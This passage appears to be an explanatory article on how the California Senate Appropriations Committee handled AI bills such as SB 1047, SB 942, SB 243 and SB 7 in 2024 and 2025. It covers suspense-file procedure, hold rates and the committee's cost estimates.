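# AI bills before the California Senate Appropriations Committee, 2024 to 2025

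## How does the California Senate Appropriations Committee decide which bills survive?

The California Senate Appropriations Committee reviews what bills would cost the state. It has seven members, and its chair in 2024 and 2025 was Anna Caballero, a Democrat from Merced. A bill with more than a trivial cost must pass the committee before the full Senate can vote on it, so the committee can stop it without a floor vote.

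The committee decided dozens of bills on artificial intelligence in 2024 and 2025. The best known were SB 1047 and SB 53, both by Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. (SB marks a bill that began in the Senate, AB one that began in the Assembly.) SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act of 2024, would have put safety duties on developers of the most powerful AI models. SB 53 came before the committee in May 2025, and at that point it covered whistleblowers at AI developers and a public computing cluster named CalCompute. The committee amended and passed both bills, each on a day when it also decided several hundred others.

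### From policy committee to suspense file

A bill goes first to one or more policy committees, whose members debate what it would do and may press the author to change it. It goes to the Appropriations Committee last. On 18 August 2025, Caballero said the committee considers what a bill would cost the state to implement and does "not look at policy issues", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2025).

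Committee staff write a short fiscal analysis that estimates a bill's costs by agency and by fund. The fund matters because the General Fund, the state's main account, pays for most programmes and is under the most pressure in a deficit, while special funds hold money set aside for particular purposes. Members receive the analysis before the hearing, and the bill's author and the public can also read it.

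The estimates cover expense to the state, so a rule that would cost AI companies a great deal but that one state employee could enforce gets a low estimate. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Rules of Procedure* for 2025–26 also define "fiscal impact" broadly. The definition includes lost revenue and "cost pressures", meaning likely demands for future spending that the bill does not itself require, and it disregards any offsetting revenue. A bill that would pay for itself through fees can therefore still count as costly. Staff write the analysis before the vote, so it does not explain the committee's decision. If the committee amends a bill, staff may issue an analysis addendum with revised costs, but they issue none for a bill the committee stops, because it has no amendments to cost.

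The same rules set the thresholds for the suspense file, the list on which the committee parks costly bills so that it can decide them together. A bill goes there if, in any single fiscal year, it would have an impact of:

- $50,000 or more on the General Fund or on private funds; or
- $150,000 or more on any special fund.

The committee judges a pilot project by the cost of running it statewide, so even a small trial can go to the suspense file.

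These thresholds are so low that a single new state post could meet the first, so they do little to separate expensive bills from those with modest costs. Caballero said that only three of the 285 measures on the 18 August 2025 agenda did not meet the criteria for suspense.

Senate Rule 28.8 allows the chair to send a bill directly to the Senate floor without a committee hearing if the chair determines that it has no significant fiscal impact. Any amendments must be nonsubstantive. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results Aug 25, 2025* (2025) include one example, AB 36, a housing bill that went to the floor under the rule. On the same day, the committee voted 6–0 to place AB 289, on speed safety in highway work zones, on the suspense file. Suspense totals exclude bills sent to the floor under Rule 28.8, so the percentage of suspense file bills that are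 held overstates the risk to a typical bill.

For the rest, referral to suspense can take seconds. CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2025) covers the 19 May hearing, which had 79 bills on its agenda. All were candidates for suspense, and every author had waived the right to present. The first was SB 7, Senator Jerry McNerney's bill on automated decision systems in employment (software that makes or helps make decisions about people, such as hiring or dismissal). No witness spoke for or against it, no member asked a question, and Caballero moved it to suspense. The state's Department of Finance had told the committee it had no files on any of the bills, and it sent nobody to the hearing.

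### Two committees and two hearings a year

At the suspense hearing, the committee announces its decision on every bill on the list in rapid succession. "Do pass" sends the bill on unchanged, and "do pass as amended" sends it on with amendments the committee has adopted. "Held in committee" means the bill does not advance, which usually ends it for the session.

The hearing takes place twice a year. In May the Senate committee decides Senate bills, which are still in their house of origin, the chamber that introduced them. In August it decides Assembly bills that have passed the Assembly, while Senate bills go to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, whose chair in both years was Buffy Wicks, an Oakland Democrat. A bill with costs in both chambers thus faces two appropriations committees, and the first committee's decision does not bind the second. For example, the Senate committee passed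 SB 1231, a bill on recycling claims for plastic packaging, by 7–0 in May 2024. Three months later, the Assembly committee's *Assembly Committee on Appropriations Suspense File* (2024) listed it as "Hold in committee".

The Senate and Assembly Appropriations Committees are easy to confuse because they meet on the same day in each round and reporters often cover them together. For example, CapRadio reported in August 2024 that SB 1047 would move forward and that AB 1814, a bill to limit police use of facial recognition, had stopped in committee. The Assembly committee made the first decision and the Senate committee made the second. The committees also have different rules. According to Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files*, the Assembly committee uses a threshold of $150,000 from any fund, but it also sends to the suspense file any bill whose main purpose is to create a task force, work group,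 report or study, whatever the bill's cost. Many AI bills are of this type.

### How to read the results

The Senate committee publishes its decisions in two forms. The summary sheet, headed "Unofficial Results", gives the bill number, the author and a motion. The detailed record adds the bill's subject and, for each bill that passed, the vote, such as 5–2. Neither gives reasons for the decisions or shows a vote on held bills, so readers can't tell who wanted those bills stopped. The vote tallies also confirm the committee's size, adding up to at most seven in May 2024 and August 2025, and at most six in May 2025.

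The committee's summary sheet and its hearing results sometimes describe the same outcome differently. The summary sheet for 23 May (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2025) lists SB 813, McNerney's bill on "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", as a "2-Year Bill", while *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results May 23, 2025* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2025) lists it as "Held in Committee and under submission". Both are correct, because the committee held it as a two-year bill, which legislators can take up again in the second year of a two-year session. California Globe's *A Look at Recent Suspense File Actions* notes that some bill authors ask for this status and that in other cases the committee assigns it. The option existed in 2025, the first year of a session, but not in 2024, the last year of the previous one.

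The share of bills held depends on whether two-year bills are counted as held. Micheli (2025), in *California Legislative House of Origin Suspense File Details*, counted 432 Senate bills that day, of which 307 passed and 125 were held, "plus" 11 two-year bills. But 307 and 125 add up to 432, so the 125 already include the 11. Without them, the share held falls from 29% to 26%.

### How many bills the committee holds

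The table below counts two-year bills as held, following the detailed record.

| Suspense hearing | Bills decided | Held | Share held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2024 | 341 Senate bills | 87 | 25.5% |
| 15 August 2024 | 515 Assembly bills | 173 | 33.6% |
| 23 May 2025 | 432 Senate bills | 125 | 28.9% |
| 29 August 2025 | 425 Assembly bills | 117 | 27.5% |
| All four | 1,713 | 502 | 29.3% |

The first and last figures are counts of the entries in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results May 16, 2024* (2024) and *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results Aug 29, 2025* (2025), respectively. RCRC's *Senate and Assembly Appropriations Committees Act on Nearly 1,200 Bills* (2025) reports that 309 bills advanced at the August 2025 hearing, one more than the official list. The August 2024 total of 515 comes from Capitol Weekly's *Capitol Briefs* and includes one bill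 that its author withdrew.

A bill on the suspense file in these two years had roughly a 70% chance of moving on, which is the base rate for the AI bills. If the committee held about three in ten of those, it treated them like other bills. The AI bills should also be compared with other bills at the same hearing, since an Assembly bill in August 2024 had clearly worse odds than a Senate bill three months before.

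In June 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom and the Legislature closed a $47 billion budget shortfall, and in May 2025 lawmakers faced a $12 billion deficit and the threat of federal funding cuts. In August 2025 Caballero told the public that the budget was balanced but that cuts were possible in later years, and that the committee would look "very, very critically" at bills with future costs.

The numbers only loosely support reporters' frequent claim that the committees cut more bills when budgets are tight. The 34% of August 2024 was well above the ten-year average of 25% that CalMatters gave for the two chambers' committees, based on Micheli's figures. Yet the committee held a smaller share of Senate bills in May 2024, when the state still faced a larger deficit, than in May 2025. In May 2026, after Newsom had presented a balanced budget and Sabrina Cervantes had replaced Caballero as chair, it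 stopped 90 of 332 bills (27%), about the usual share, according to CalMatters (2026). Five hearings are too few to settle the question, and the size of the deficit is a crude measure of how worried legislators are about money, but something other than the budget seems to keep the rate near its usual level.

### The complaint about secrecy

Lawmakers settle the results in private before the hearing, which only announces them, CalMatters (2025) reported. Critics say this makes the suspense file a convenient place to kill a controversial bill, please a powerful interest group or shorten the floor agenda, with the budget as the stated reason. Senate Republican leader Brian Jones called the process "anti-democratic" in May 2025, after the committee had stopped his bill to keep sex offenders from leaving prison through the elderly parole programme. Jones was hardly neutral, but RCRC, which represents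 rural counties and follows hundreds of bills through the process, also describes the hearings as "notably opaque".

Caballero, the committee's chair, responds that it weighs cost. In August 2024, Caballero told CapRadio that members had looked for less expensive bills and had offered amendments to reduce the cost of others. "It's an inexact process, but that's what we were trying to do," Caballero said. Caballero opened the May 2025 hearing by defending the procedure and noting that the results would go online, then left to catch a flight without discussing the decisions with reporters. Posting the results addresses complaints about access, but critics mainly object to the lack of reasons given for the decisions.

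Some evidence suggests that the committee considers more than cost. Its rules confine authors and witnesses to fiscal matters but allow the chair and members to raise policy. Caballero did so in May 2025 over Wiener's bill to limit environmental lawsuits against housing projects. The committee passed the bill, and Caballero said negotiations would continue in order to help meet housing needs "without compromising environmental protections".

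A bill's author also seems to affect its chances. On 23 May 2025 the committee held 47% of Republican bills, by Micheli's count, and about a quarter of Democratic ones. That day's summary sheet lists 16 bills by Caballero, the committee's chair, of which 15 passed and one became a two-year bill. But a chair presumably knows better than most how to write a bill that will clear the committee, and Republican bills may cost more on average, since several proposed tax breaks or longer prison terms. A fair test would compare bills with similar cost estimates.

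Even that test has a limit, because cost and policy concerns often favor the same decision. In May 2025, the committee also stopped a bill that would have raised penalties for supplying fentanyl to minors. Criminal justice reformers opposed it, and one of their standard arguments is that imprisoning more people costs the state too much. Senators who disliked the bill and senators worried about the prison budget would both have wanted to hold it.

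## What happened to the Senate's AI bills in May 2024?

On 16 May 2024 the Senate Appropriations Committee acted on ten AI bills among the 341 on its suspense file. According to its results for the day, it passed eight, five of them with amendments, and held two.

| Bill | Author | Purpose | Decision | Later fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 892 | Padilla | Risk standard for automated decision systems that the state buys | Do pass, 7–0 | Vetoed |
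| SB 893 | Padilla | State AI research hub | Do pass, 7–0 | Held in the Assembly Appropriations Committee |
| SB 896 | Dodd | Rules for state agencies' own use of AI | Do pass as amended, 7–0 | Became law |
| SB 942 | Becker | Labels and detection tools for AI-generated content | Do pass as amended, 5–0 | Became law |
| SB 1047 | Wiener | Safety duties on developers of the most powerful models | Do pass as amended, 5–0 | Vetoed |
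| SB 1120 | Becker | Limits on AI in health insurers' decisions about treatment | Do pass, 7–0 | Became law |
| SB 1288 | Becker | Working group on AI in public schools | Do pass as amended, 7–0 | Became law |
| SB 1446 | Smallwood-Cuevas | Self-checkout and workplace technology in grocery and drug stores | Do pass as amended, 5–2 | Did not become law |
| SB 970 | Ashby | Warnings to users of tools that make synthetic images, video and voices | Held in committee | Ended there |
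| SB 1228 | Padilla | Identity checks on influential users of large online platforms | Held in committee | Ended there |

The committee held two of the ten AI bills (20%), compared with 25.5% of all the bills it decided that day. The gap is not meaningful with so few bills, since at the general rate the committee would have held two or three of them. The share also depends on what counts as an AI bill. The committee passed SB 915, on local control of autonomous vehicles, and SB 1298, on power plants for data centres, and counting them would lower the share held to 17%.

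The bills had reached the suspense file with very little discussion. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results Apr 29, 2024* (2024) shows that the committee placed SB 892, SB 893 and SB 896 on the file by 5–0 and postponed SB 1446. A week later, at a hearing with 99 measures on the agenda, it moved SB 942, SB 970, SB 1047 and SB 1288 there without objection. CalMatters' transcript of that hearing shows that nobody spoke on SB 942 or SB 1288. The only person who spoke on SB 970 and SB 1047 was Chris Micheli, the lobbyist whose tallies of suspense results CalMatters uses. He supported both bills for the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce. The Department of Finance had no file on any of the 99 measures.

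### SB 942 and the state registry

SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, was a bill by Senator Josh Becker to help people recognise AI-generated content. It applied to businesses whose generative AI systems were open to the public in California and averaged more than one million monthly users over the previous year. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) sets out what the March version required of such a provider:

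- It had to offer the public a free-standing way to check whether its own system had produced a given piece of content, by uploading the content or a link to it.
- It had to put a visible label on images, text and video, and record in the file which tool had made the content and when.
- It had to embed an imperceptible mark, detectable by machine, in images, audio and video.
- Its contracts had to forbid licensees from removing the labels and marks, and it had to cut off access if it had reason to believe that a licensee had done so.

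The penalty was $5,000 per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation, and only the Attorney General could sue a provider.

The March version also required each provider to register with the state's Department of Technology and supply a link to its detection tool. The department would publish the names and links in a Generative AI Registry and could charge a registration fee. At least once every two years, it would review the labelling rules and recommend changes to the Legislature.

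CalMatters' *SB 942* (2024) reproduces the committee staff's fiscal analysis for the 6 May hearing. The Department of Technology expected to spend about $1.59 million in the first year and $3.02 million a year after that, mostly on staff. Its figures included recruiting and training specialists in generative AI. The Department of Justice expected to spend $359,000 on litigation in the first year and $637,000 a year after that, from a special fund. The combined total was about $1.95 million in the first year and $3.65 million a year after that, with the Department of Technology accounting for more than four-fifths.

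The General Fund would have paid to set up the registry. Staff expected the registration fee to offset the Department of Technology's ongoing costs, including its reviews of labels and detection tools. The fee probably could not have covered all of these costs, because the Senate Governmental Organization Committee had described it as limited to the cost of administering the registry.

On 16 May the Appropriations Committee struck the registry from the bill. In the analysis addendum, staff replaced the Department of Technology's figures with an "unknown cost" for the review every two years, and warned that the General Fund cost could still be significant if the department needed specialist staff. The Department of Justice's estimate did not change. The addendum's summary of the bill still mentions the registry because staff wrote that summary for the March version. The Senate floor analysis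 of the amended bill lists no registration requirement.

The amendments removed the registration and almost certainly lowered the state's total spending, since the department no longer had to build and run the registry. Staff did not estimate the saving. The benefit to the General Fund is less clear, because the fee was removed too and taxpayers would have to cover the cost of the reviews. The committee's rules disregard offsetting revenue, so removing a fee-funded programme counts as saving its whole cost.

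The committee left in place the duties on AI companies that the companies had objected to. The trade group TechNet and its allies argued that no program could watermark text. They also cited University of Maryland researchers who had broken every available watermark and inserted false ones. The Assembly later addressed these complaints by removing text from the labelling rules, making the visible label an option that providers must offer users, and requiring some of the information in the hidden mark only where feasible and reasonable. By August the Assembly's fiscal comments no longer listed any cost for the Department of Technology. SB 942 became law in September 2024, and AB 853 of 2025 amends it.

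### SB 896 and the cost to state agencies

SB 896, by Senator Bill Dodd, dealt with AI inside state government and would have put into law much of Newsom's September 2023 executive order on generative AI. The staff analysis for the 29 April hearing, in CalMatters' *SB 896* (2024), shows how many agencies the bill would have involved.

The Office of Data and Innovation, the Department of Technology and the Government Operations Agency had to report on the benefits and risks of generative AI and write guidelines on its effects on vulnerable communities. The state's cybersecurity and threat assessment centres had to analyse threats to energy and other critical infrastructure when the director of Emergency Services thought it appropriate. The Department of General Services had to help write purchasing guidelines and update the state's contract terms. Every agency had to list its high-risk uses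 of generative AI on request. If an agency used generative AI to communicate with the public, it had to say so and explain how to reach a human employee.

The April version covered automated decision systems as well as generative AI. An agency would have had to evaluate the risks of any such system before adopting it. A high-risk system would also have needed testing, steps to reduce the risks, approval from the agency's director or a delegate, and monitoring once in use.

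| Agency | Estimate for 29 April | Estimate after the 16 May amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Government Operations Agency and Department of Technology | Millions to tens of millions of dollars, shared with the two offices below | Hundreds of thousands to millions |
| Office of Emergency Services | Included above | Millions |
| Office of Data and Innovation | Included above | Not listed |
| Department of General Services | About $200,000 once, plus $1.55 million a year | Hundreds of thousands to millions |
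| Other state agencies | Hundreds of thousands to millions | Hundreds of thousands to millions |

The Department of General Services based its yearly figure on seven new information technology posts. Staff cited the Air Resources Board as an example of the cost to other agencies. The board expected to spend about $2.2 million a year from a special fund.

The amendments cut the rules on automated decision systems and left the rest of the bill unchanged. Staff listed this cut under "Author Amendments", whereas they had listed the removal of SB 942's registry under "Committee Amendments". Formally, Dodd proposed the cut and the committee accepted it. But an author may offer a cut because the committee is likely to demand it, so the label is weak evidence of who wanted the change.

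The highest figure in the staff's cost estimate fell from tens of millions of dollars to millions. This suggests that the amended bill would cost less, but the ranges are too wide to calculate a saving. The range for other agencies did not change, and the new range for the Department of General Services is consistent with its old figures. The new estimate left out the Office of Data and Innovation, even though the amended bill still gave it duties.

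All of these figures may also overstate what the bill would have added. The state had published its first report on generative AI in November 2023 and its first purchasing guidelines in March 2024. On 9 May, a week before the committee's decision, the Government Operations Agency announced pilot projects with five vendors for $1 each. Agencies were doing this work under the executive order and would presumably have continued some of it without SB 896.

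Dodd's SB 313 of 2023 would have created an Office of Artificial Intelligence within the Department of Technology, but the committee held it on the suspense file, according to the California Senate's *California at the Forefront*. SB 896 kept the earlier bill's requirement that agencies disclose their use of AI, but gave the work to existing agencies. Relying on existing agencies may have improved the bill's chances, but it can't have been essential, since on the same day the committee passed SB 893, which would have set up a new research hub.

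The Assembly narrowed SB 896 further before it became law in September 2024. The final version requires the Department of Technology to update the report on generative AI, and the Office of Emergency Services to analyse risks to critical infrastructure. It also keeps the disclosure rule for agencies that use generative AI to communicate with the public about services and benefits.

### The bills that passed unchanged

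The committee sent SB 892, SB 893 and SB 1120 to the floor without amendments, so it did not reduce their cost to the state.

SB 892, by Senator Steve Padilla, overlapped with the rules Dodd had dropped from SB 896. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Public contracts* (2024), it required the Department of Technology to set a risk management standard for automated decision systems. Once the standard was in force, a state agency could not sign a contract for such a system unless the contract provided for a risk assessment. Padilla's bill applied to purchases, while the dropped rules applied whenever an agency adopted a system, including one it had built itself.

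Government Technology's *CA Legislation Would Create AI Risk Standard, Research Hub* reported that the full Senate passed SB 892 and SB 893 unanimously. Newsom vetoed SB 892 in September, according to CalMatters' *SB 892* (2024). Dodd's rules were already gone, and neither bill introduced risk assessments for the state's automated decision systems that year.

SB 893 would have placed the research hub in the Government Operations Agency. The hub was meant to help government, universities and companies work together on AI and to widen lawful access to government data for research. The two appropriations committees disagreed more clearly on this bill than on any of the other nine. The Senate committee passed it 7–0. LegiScan's *CA SB893* (2024) shows that the Assembly Appropriations Committee placed it on its own suspense file on 7 August, and CalMatters' *SB 893* (2024) shows that the committee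 held it eight days later.

SB 1120, Becker's health insurance bill, requires a doctor or other qualified professional, rather than an AI tool, to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. Like SB 942, it regulates private companies, but it passed with all seven votes.

### Were the held bills the expensive ones?

The committee gave no reason for holding SB 970 or SB 1228, and its results for the day contain no cost figures. Both bills met the cost thresholds for the suspense file, but those thresholds are too low to show whether the two bills would cost more than the ones that passed.

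The committee passed SB 896 when staff still expected it to cost several agencies millions of dollars, so a high cost alone was not enough to stop an AI bill. It also seems unlikely that either held bill would have cost more than SB 896. Both placed their main duties on private companies, and SB 942, a bill of the same kind, would have cost under $4 million a year even with its registry. But they could well have cost more than SB 942 did without the registry, and the committee may have seen no equally easy way to reduce their cost.

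SB 1047 makes it harder to find a consistent rule in how the committee treated new state functions. Wiener's bill would have created the CalCompute cluster and a Division of Frontier Models in the Government Operations Agency to oversee the largest AI systems. The committee amended the bill, but the division was still in it when it reached the Assembly Judiciary Committee. The committee therefore let a new AI regulator go forward on the same day it removed a public list of AI companies from SB 942.

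An author's standing with the committee does not explain the results either. Senator Angelique Ashby was a member, but the committee held Ashby's SB 970 while passing 11 of Ashby's other 12 bills. Becker was also a member, and the committee passed all three of Becker's AI bills but held four of Becker's nine other bills. Padilla, who was not a member, had 18 bills on the list and lost eight, including SB 1228. The hearing transcript shows no organised opposition to SB 970, and the only speaker supported it, although opponents had other ways to reach senators. Ashby returned to the subject in 2025 with SB 11.

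Members' policy views explain the votes on the bills that passed better than the bills' costs do. Both Republican members, Brian Jones and Kelly Seyarto, voted for SB 896, which had no registered opposition and would have cost more than SB 942. They cast no vote on SB 942, which the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups opposed. LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024) lists the two senators as absent for that vote, but they voted on SB 896 the same day, so they probably chose to abstain. Neither voted when SB 942 passed the full Senate 32–1.

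## What happened to the Senate's AI bills in May 2025?

On 23 May 2025 the Senate Appropriations Committee acted on 13 AI bills among the 432 bills on its suspense file. Its results show that it passed nine, four of them with amendments, and held the other four.

| Bill | Author | Purpose | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 7 | McNerney | Limits on automated decision systems at work | Do pass, 5–1 |
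| SB 238 | Smallwood-Cuevas | Notice to the state of workplace surveillance tools | Do pass, 5–1 |
| SB 243 | Padilla | Safety duties on operators of companion chatbots | Do pass, 5–0 |
| SB 503 | Weber Pierson | Checks on AI tools that support decisions about patient care | Do pass, 6–0 |
| SB 833 | McNerney | Human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure | Do pass, 6–0 |
| SB 11 | Ashby | Synthetic images, video and voices, the subject of SB 970 in 2024 | Do pass as amended, 6–0 |
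| SB 53 | Wiener | Whistleblowers at AI developers, and the CalCompute cluster | Do pass as amended, 6–0 |
| SB 420 | Padilla | Assessments of high-risk automated decision systems | Do pass as amended, 4–1 |
| SB 524 | Arreguín | Disclosure of AI use in police reports | Do pass as amended, 5–1 |
| SB 366 | Smallwood-Cuevas | Study of AI's effect on workers' well-being | Held in committee |
| SB 468 | Becker | Data security for high-risk AI systems | Held in committee |
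| SB 579 | Padilla | Working group on mental health and AI | Held in committee |
| SB 813 | McNerney | Private bodies to certify AI models | Held as a two-year bill |

The committee held 31% of the AI bills, compared with 29% of all the bills it decided that day. One different decision would have moved the AI share by eight percentage points, so the two figures are about as close as they could be with so few AI bills. The table leaves out three bills on software that sets rents or prices (SB 52, SB 295 and SB 384), all of which the committee passed. Counting them would lower the share of AI bills held to 25%.

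The earlier votes to place bills on the suspense file did not indicate which bills would pass. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results May 12, 2025* (2025) show that the committee placed SB 243, SB 366, SB 503 and SB 813 on the file, each by a 7–0 vote. Eleven days later, it passed two of them and held the other two.

### SB 243 and companion chatbots

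SB 243 regulates companion chatbots, which are AI systems that converse in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over many conversations. Padilla argued for the bill by citing a Florida teenager who died by suicide after forming an emotional attachment to a chatbot. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025) sets out what the final version requires of a company that operates one:

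- It must have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish the details. The protocol has to include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.
- It must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled.
- If it knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the user is talking to AI and give a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.
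- It must warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the Office of Suicide Prevention in the state's Department of Public Health. The reports may not contain personal information about users, and the office must post data from them online.

The bill lets an injured person sue to enforce these duties, which is called a private right of action. It does not require a state agency to enforce them. A user who wins can get a court order, legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

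The version that the committee passed in May was stricter. It also required third-party audits. The Assembly later removed that requirement, added exemptions and delayed the start date. Industry groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the bill. The foundation argued that several of the bill's rules restricted speech and were too vague or too broad to survive in court.

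Committee staff said the Department of Public Health would face "unknown, potentially significant" General Fund costs to collect and post the data. They said the courts would also face unknown, potentially significant costs from new lawsuits, which fixed damages might encourage. They noted that a day in court costs about $10,500 in staff time and that more than ten days could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

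At that rate, ten days would cost $105,000, and it would take about twenty to reach the hundreds of thousands. Five days would cost $52,500, which would exceed the suspense file threshold if the General Fund paid, so a single trial could make a bill a suspense candidate. But the superior courts received more than 4.8 million cases in 2023–24, and a few suits against chatbot companies would add little to that caseload.

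The Department of Justice had expected to spend $637,000 a year enforcing SB 942, the 2024 bill on labels for AI-generated content. SB 243 relied on a private right of action, which needed no department staff, so its enforcement cost appeared only as an unknown sum for the courts. This may make a bill look cheaper, although a committee worried about open-ended costs could equally prefer a known figure.

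By September the Department of Public Health had told the Assembly committee that it could do the work with its existing employees. The department may have revised its view after the Assembly narrowed the bill, or Senate staff may have been cautious. Either way, the Senate committee had passed SB 243 without amendments before its cost was clear.

The full Senate passed the bill 28–5 in June, and the Assembly passed it 59–1 in September. Newsom signed it on 13 October, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300* (2026) describes Padilla's SB 300 as strengthening the new law. SB 300 passed the Senate 38–0 in January 2026 and went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee in July, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300* (2026).

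### SB 7 and decisions about workers

McNerney's SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", applied to private employers and to state and local government. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it. The version that passed the Senate in June barred employers from relying primarily on an automated decision system to promote, discipline or dismiss a worker without human oversight, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *CA Senate Approves McNerney’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’ to Ensure Human Oversight*. It also barred systems that use personal information to predict what workers will do. LegiScan's *CA SB7* (2025) lists no Senate amendment after 1 May, so the Appropriations Committee approved the same text that the Senate passed.

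The Assembly weakened the bill considerably. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7* (2025) reports that the Assembly removed the duties on companies that supply the systems, the ban on predicting behaviour, workers' right to appeal a decision or correct their data, and the private right of action. It also replaced a penalty for each violation with a flat $500 penalty.

Under the final version, an employer had to notify affected workers in writing at least 30 days before introducing a system, and tell job applicants if it would use one in hiring. An employer could not rely solely on a system to discipline or dismiss a worker or to deactivate a contractor's account. If it relied primarily on one, a human reviewer had to examine the output along with other relevant information, such as personnel files or a supervisor's evaluation, and the employer then had to tell the worker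 that it had used the system. Workers could request a year of the data behind such a decision. Employers could not use customer ratings as the main input to a system that made employment decisions.

The Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces wage and workplace law, would have investigated complaints, ordered temporary relief, issued citations and brought lawsuits. Public prosecutors could also have enforced the bill. In August, the California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *SB 7* (2025) reported that the commissioner expected to spend at least $603,000 in the first year and $570,000 a year after that, from a special fund. These figures assumed no more than a few dozen complaints a year. Committee staff thought this was probably too few for a state with nearly 17 million wage and salary workers, and said the cost could reach millions of dollars a year.

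The largest expense might have come from the state being an employer itself. Staff did not know how many agencies used automated decision systems, so they gave the example of ten agencies each hiring two people at $150,000 a person, which would cost $3 million a year. Local governments would have had similar costs that the state would not reimburse. This helps explain why the State Association of Counties and other local government groups joined business groups in opposing the bill.

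The August estimate covered a version of the bill that, like the Senate's, still allowed appeals and private lawsuits. The Senate committee therefore probably passed a bill that was at least as expensive, and it did so without amendments. The estimate is a poor guide to the final bill's cost because it includes the cost of handling appeals, which the Assembly later removed. The September floor analysis, written after that change, still reprinted the estimate in full.

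Kelly Seyarto cast the only committee vote against SB 7. The other Republican member, Megan Dahle, cast no vote on SB 7 or SB 243 and was probably absent, since no bill that day received more than six votes. If Dahle was absent, Seyarto voted for every bill that passed 6–0, including SB 833, which placed duties on state agencies, and SB 53. The votes against SB 238, SB 420 and SB 524 were probably Seyarto's too. This suggests that Seyarto objected more to particular kinds of regulation than to state spending.

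Nobody spoke against SB 7 at the May hearing, but about 70 organisations had registered opposition by September, so silence at the hearing doesn't show that a bill had no opponents. Employers objected that the definition of an automated decision system covered any software that merely assisted with a decision, even one about scheduling. They also said that a right to correct data could let workers rewrite their own time records.

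Newsom vetoed SB 7 the day he signed SB 243, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7* reproduces his veto message. Newsom shared McNerney's concern about harm to workers but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used even harmless tools. He thought the limit on customer ratings would remove a useful way to reward good employees. He also wanted to see how well the California Privacy Protection Agency's forthcoming rules worked before adding a new law. CalMatters had reported in August that the agency weakened those rules under pressure from lawmakers, business groups and Newsom.

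The message did not mention the cost to the state. McNerney tried again in 2026 with SB 947, which kept limits on automated discipline and dismissal (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *SB 947*, 2026). The bill passed the Senate 29–9 and was before an Assembly committee in June (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, *SB 947*, 2026).

Two other bills that passed in May addressed some of the same issues. SB 420 required companies that develop or use high-risk automated decision systems to assess the systems' effects. It also gave people a right to know when such a system had been used on them and, where technically feasible, to appeal, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 420* (2025). SB 238 required employers to notify the Department of Industrial Relations of their workplace surveillance tools, according to Wilson Turner Kosmo's *June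 2025 Legislative Update* (2025). The law firm reported in September that several workplace surveillance bills had stalled for the year, and SB 238 was almost certainly one of them.

### SB 468 and the cost of enforcement

Becker's SB 468 would have required businesses to protect personal information that their high-risk AI systems processed. Each business would have needed a written security programme with an employee in charge of it, staff training, encryption, access controls and a review at least once a year. A violation would have counted as a deceptive trade practice.

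The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 468* (2025) reports that the Department of Justice estimated its costs at $600,000 a year or less. The department wanted one deputy attorney general, one legal secretary and $150,000 for outside consultants. The California Privacy Protection Agency expected to absorb the cost of writing rules in the near term. For court costs, committee staff used the same figure of $10,500 a day, and almost the same wording, as they had for SB 243.

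SB 468's enforcement costs were not high, but staff also expected costs to state and local agencies, which might have to comply themselves or pay more for software if suppliers passed on their own costs. In total, these costs "may be in the millions of dollars" a year.

This larger estimate is open to doubt. The bill's duties applied to "covered deployers", which it defined as businesses under the state's consumer privacy law. That law defines a business as an organisation run for profit, so a state agency would not ordinarily qualify. Agencies could still have faced higher prices from suppliers, but those are harder to predict.

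| | SB 7 | SB 243 | SB 468 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main state agency | At least $603,000 in the first year, then $570,000 a year | Unknown, potentially significant | $600,000 a year or less |
| Compliance by state agencies | $3 million a year in staff's illustration | None listed | Possibly millions a year, including local agencies |
| Courts | Unknown, potentially significant | Unknown, potentially significant | Unknown, potentially significant |
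| Committee's decision | Do pass | Do pass | Held |

SB 7 and SB 468 seem to have had similar costs, but the Senate committee passed SB 7 unchanged and held SB 468. The comparison is rough because the figures for SB 7 come from Assembly staff and date from three months after the committee's vote. Cost may have been a reason to hold SB 468, but it does not explain why SB 7 fared better.

Opposition on policy grounds is not an obvious explanation either. The Senate Judiciary Committee had passed SB 468 by 11–0 and SB 7 by 11–2. Support from the state's main union federation could have helped SB 7 in the Appropriations Committee, which had a Democratic majority, but the committee held another labour bill, SB 366, which proposed a study of how AI affects workers.

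### Bills that gave work to the state

The other three held bills would mainly have created work for state government. SB 366 called for a study and SB 579 for a working group. Under SB 813, the Attorney General would have designated private organisations to certify AI models, provided that the organisations ensured the models' risks were acceptably mitigated.

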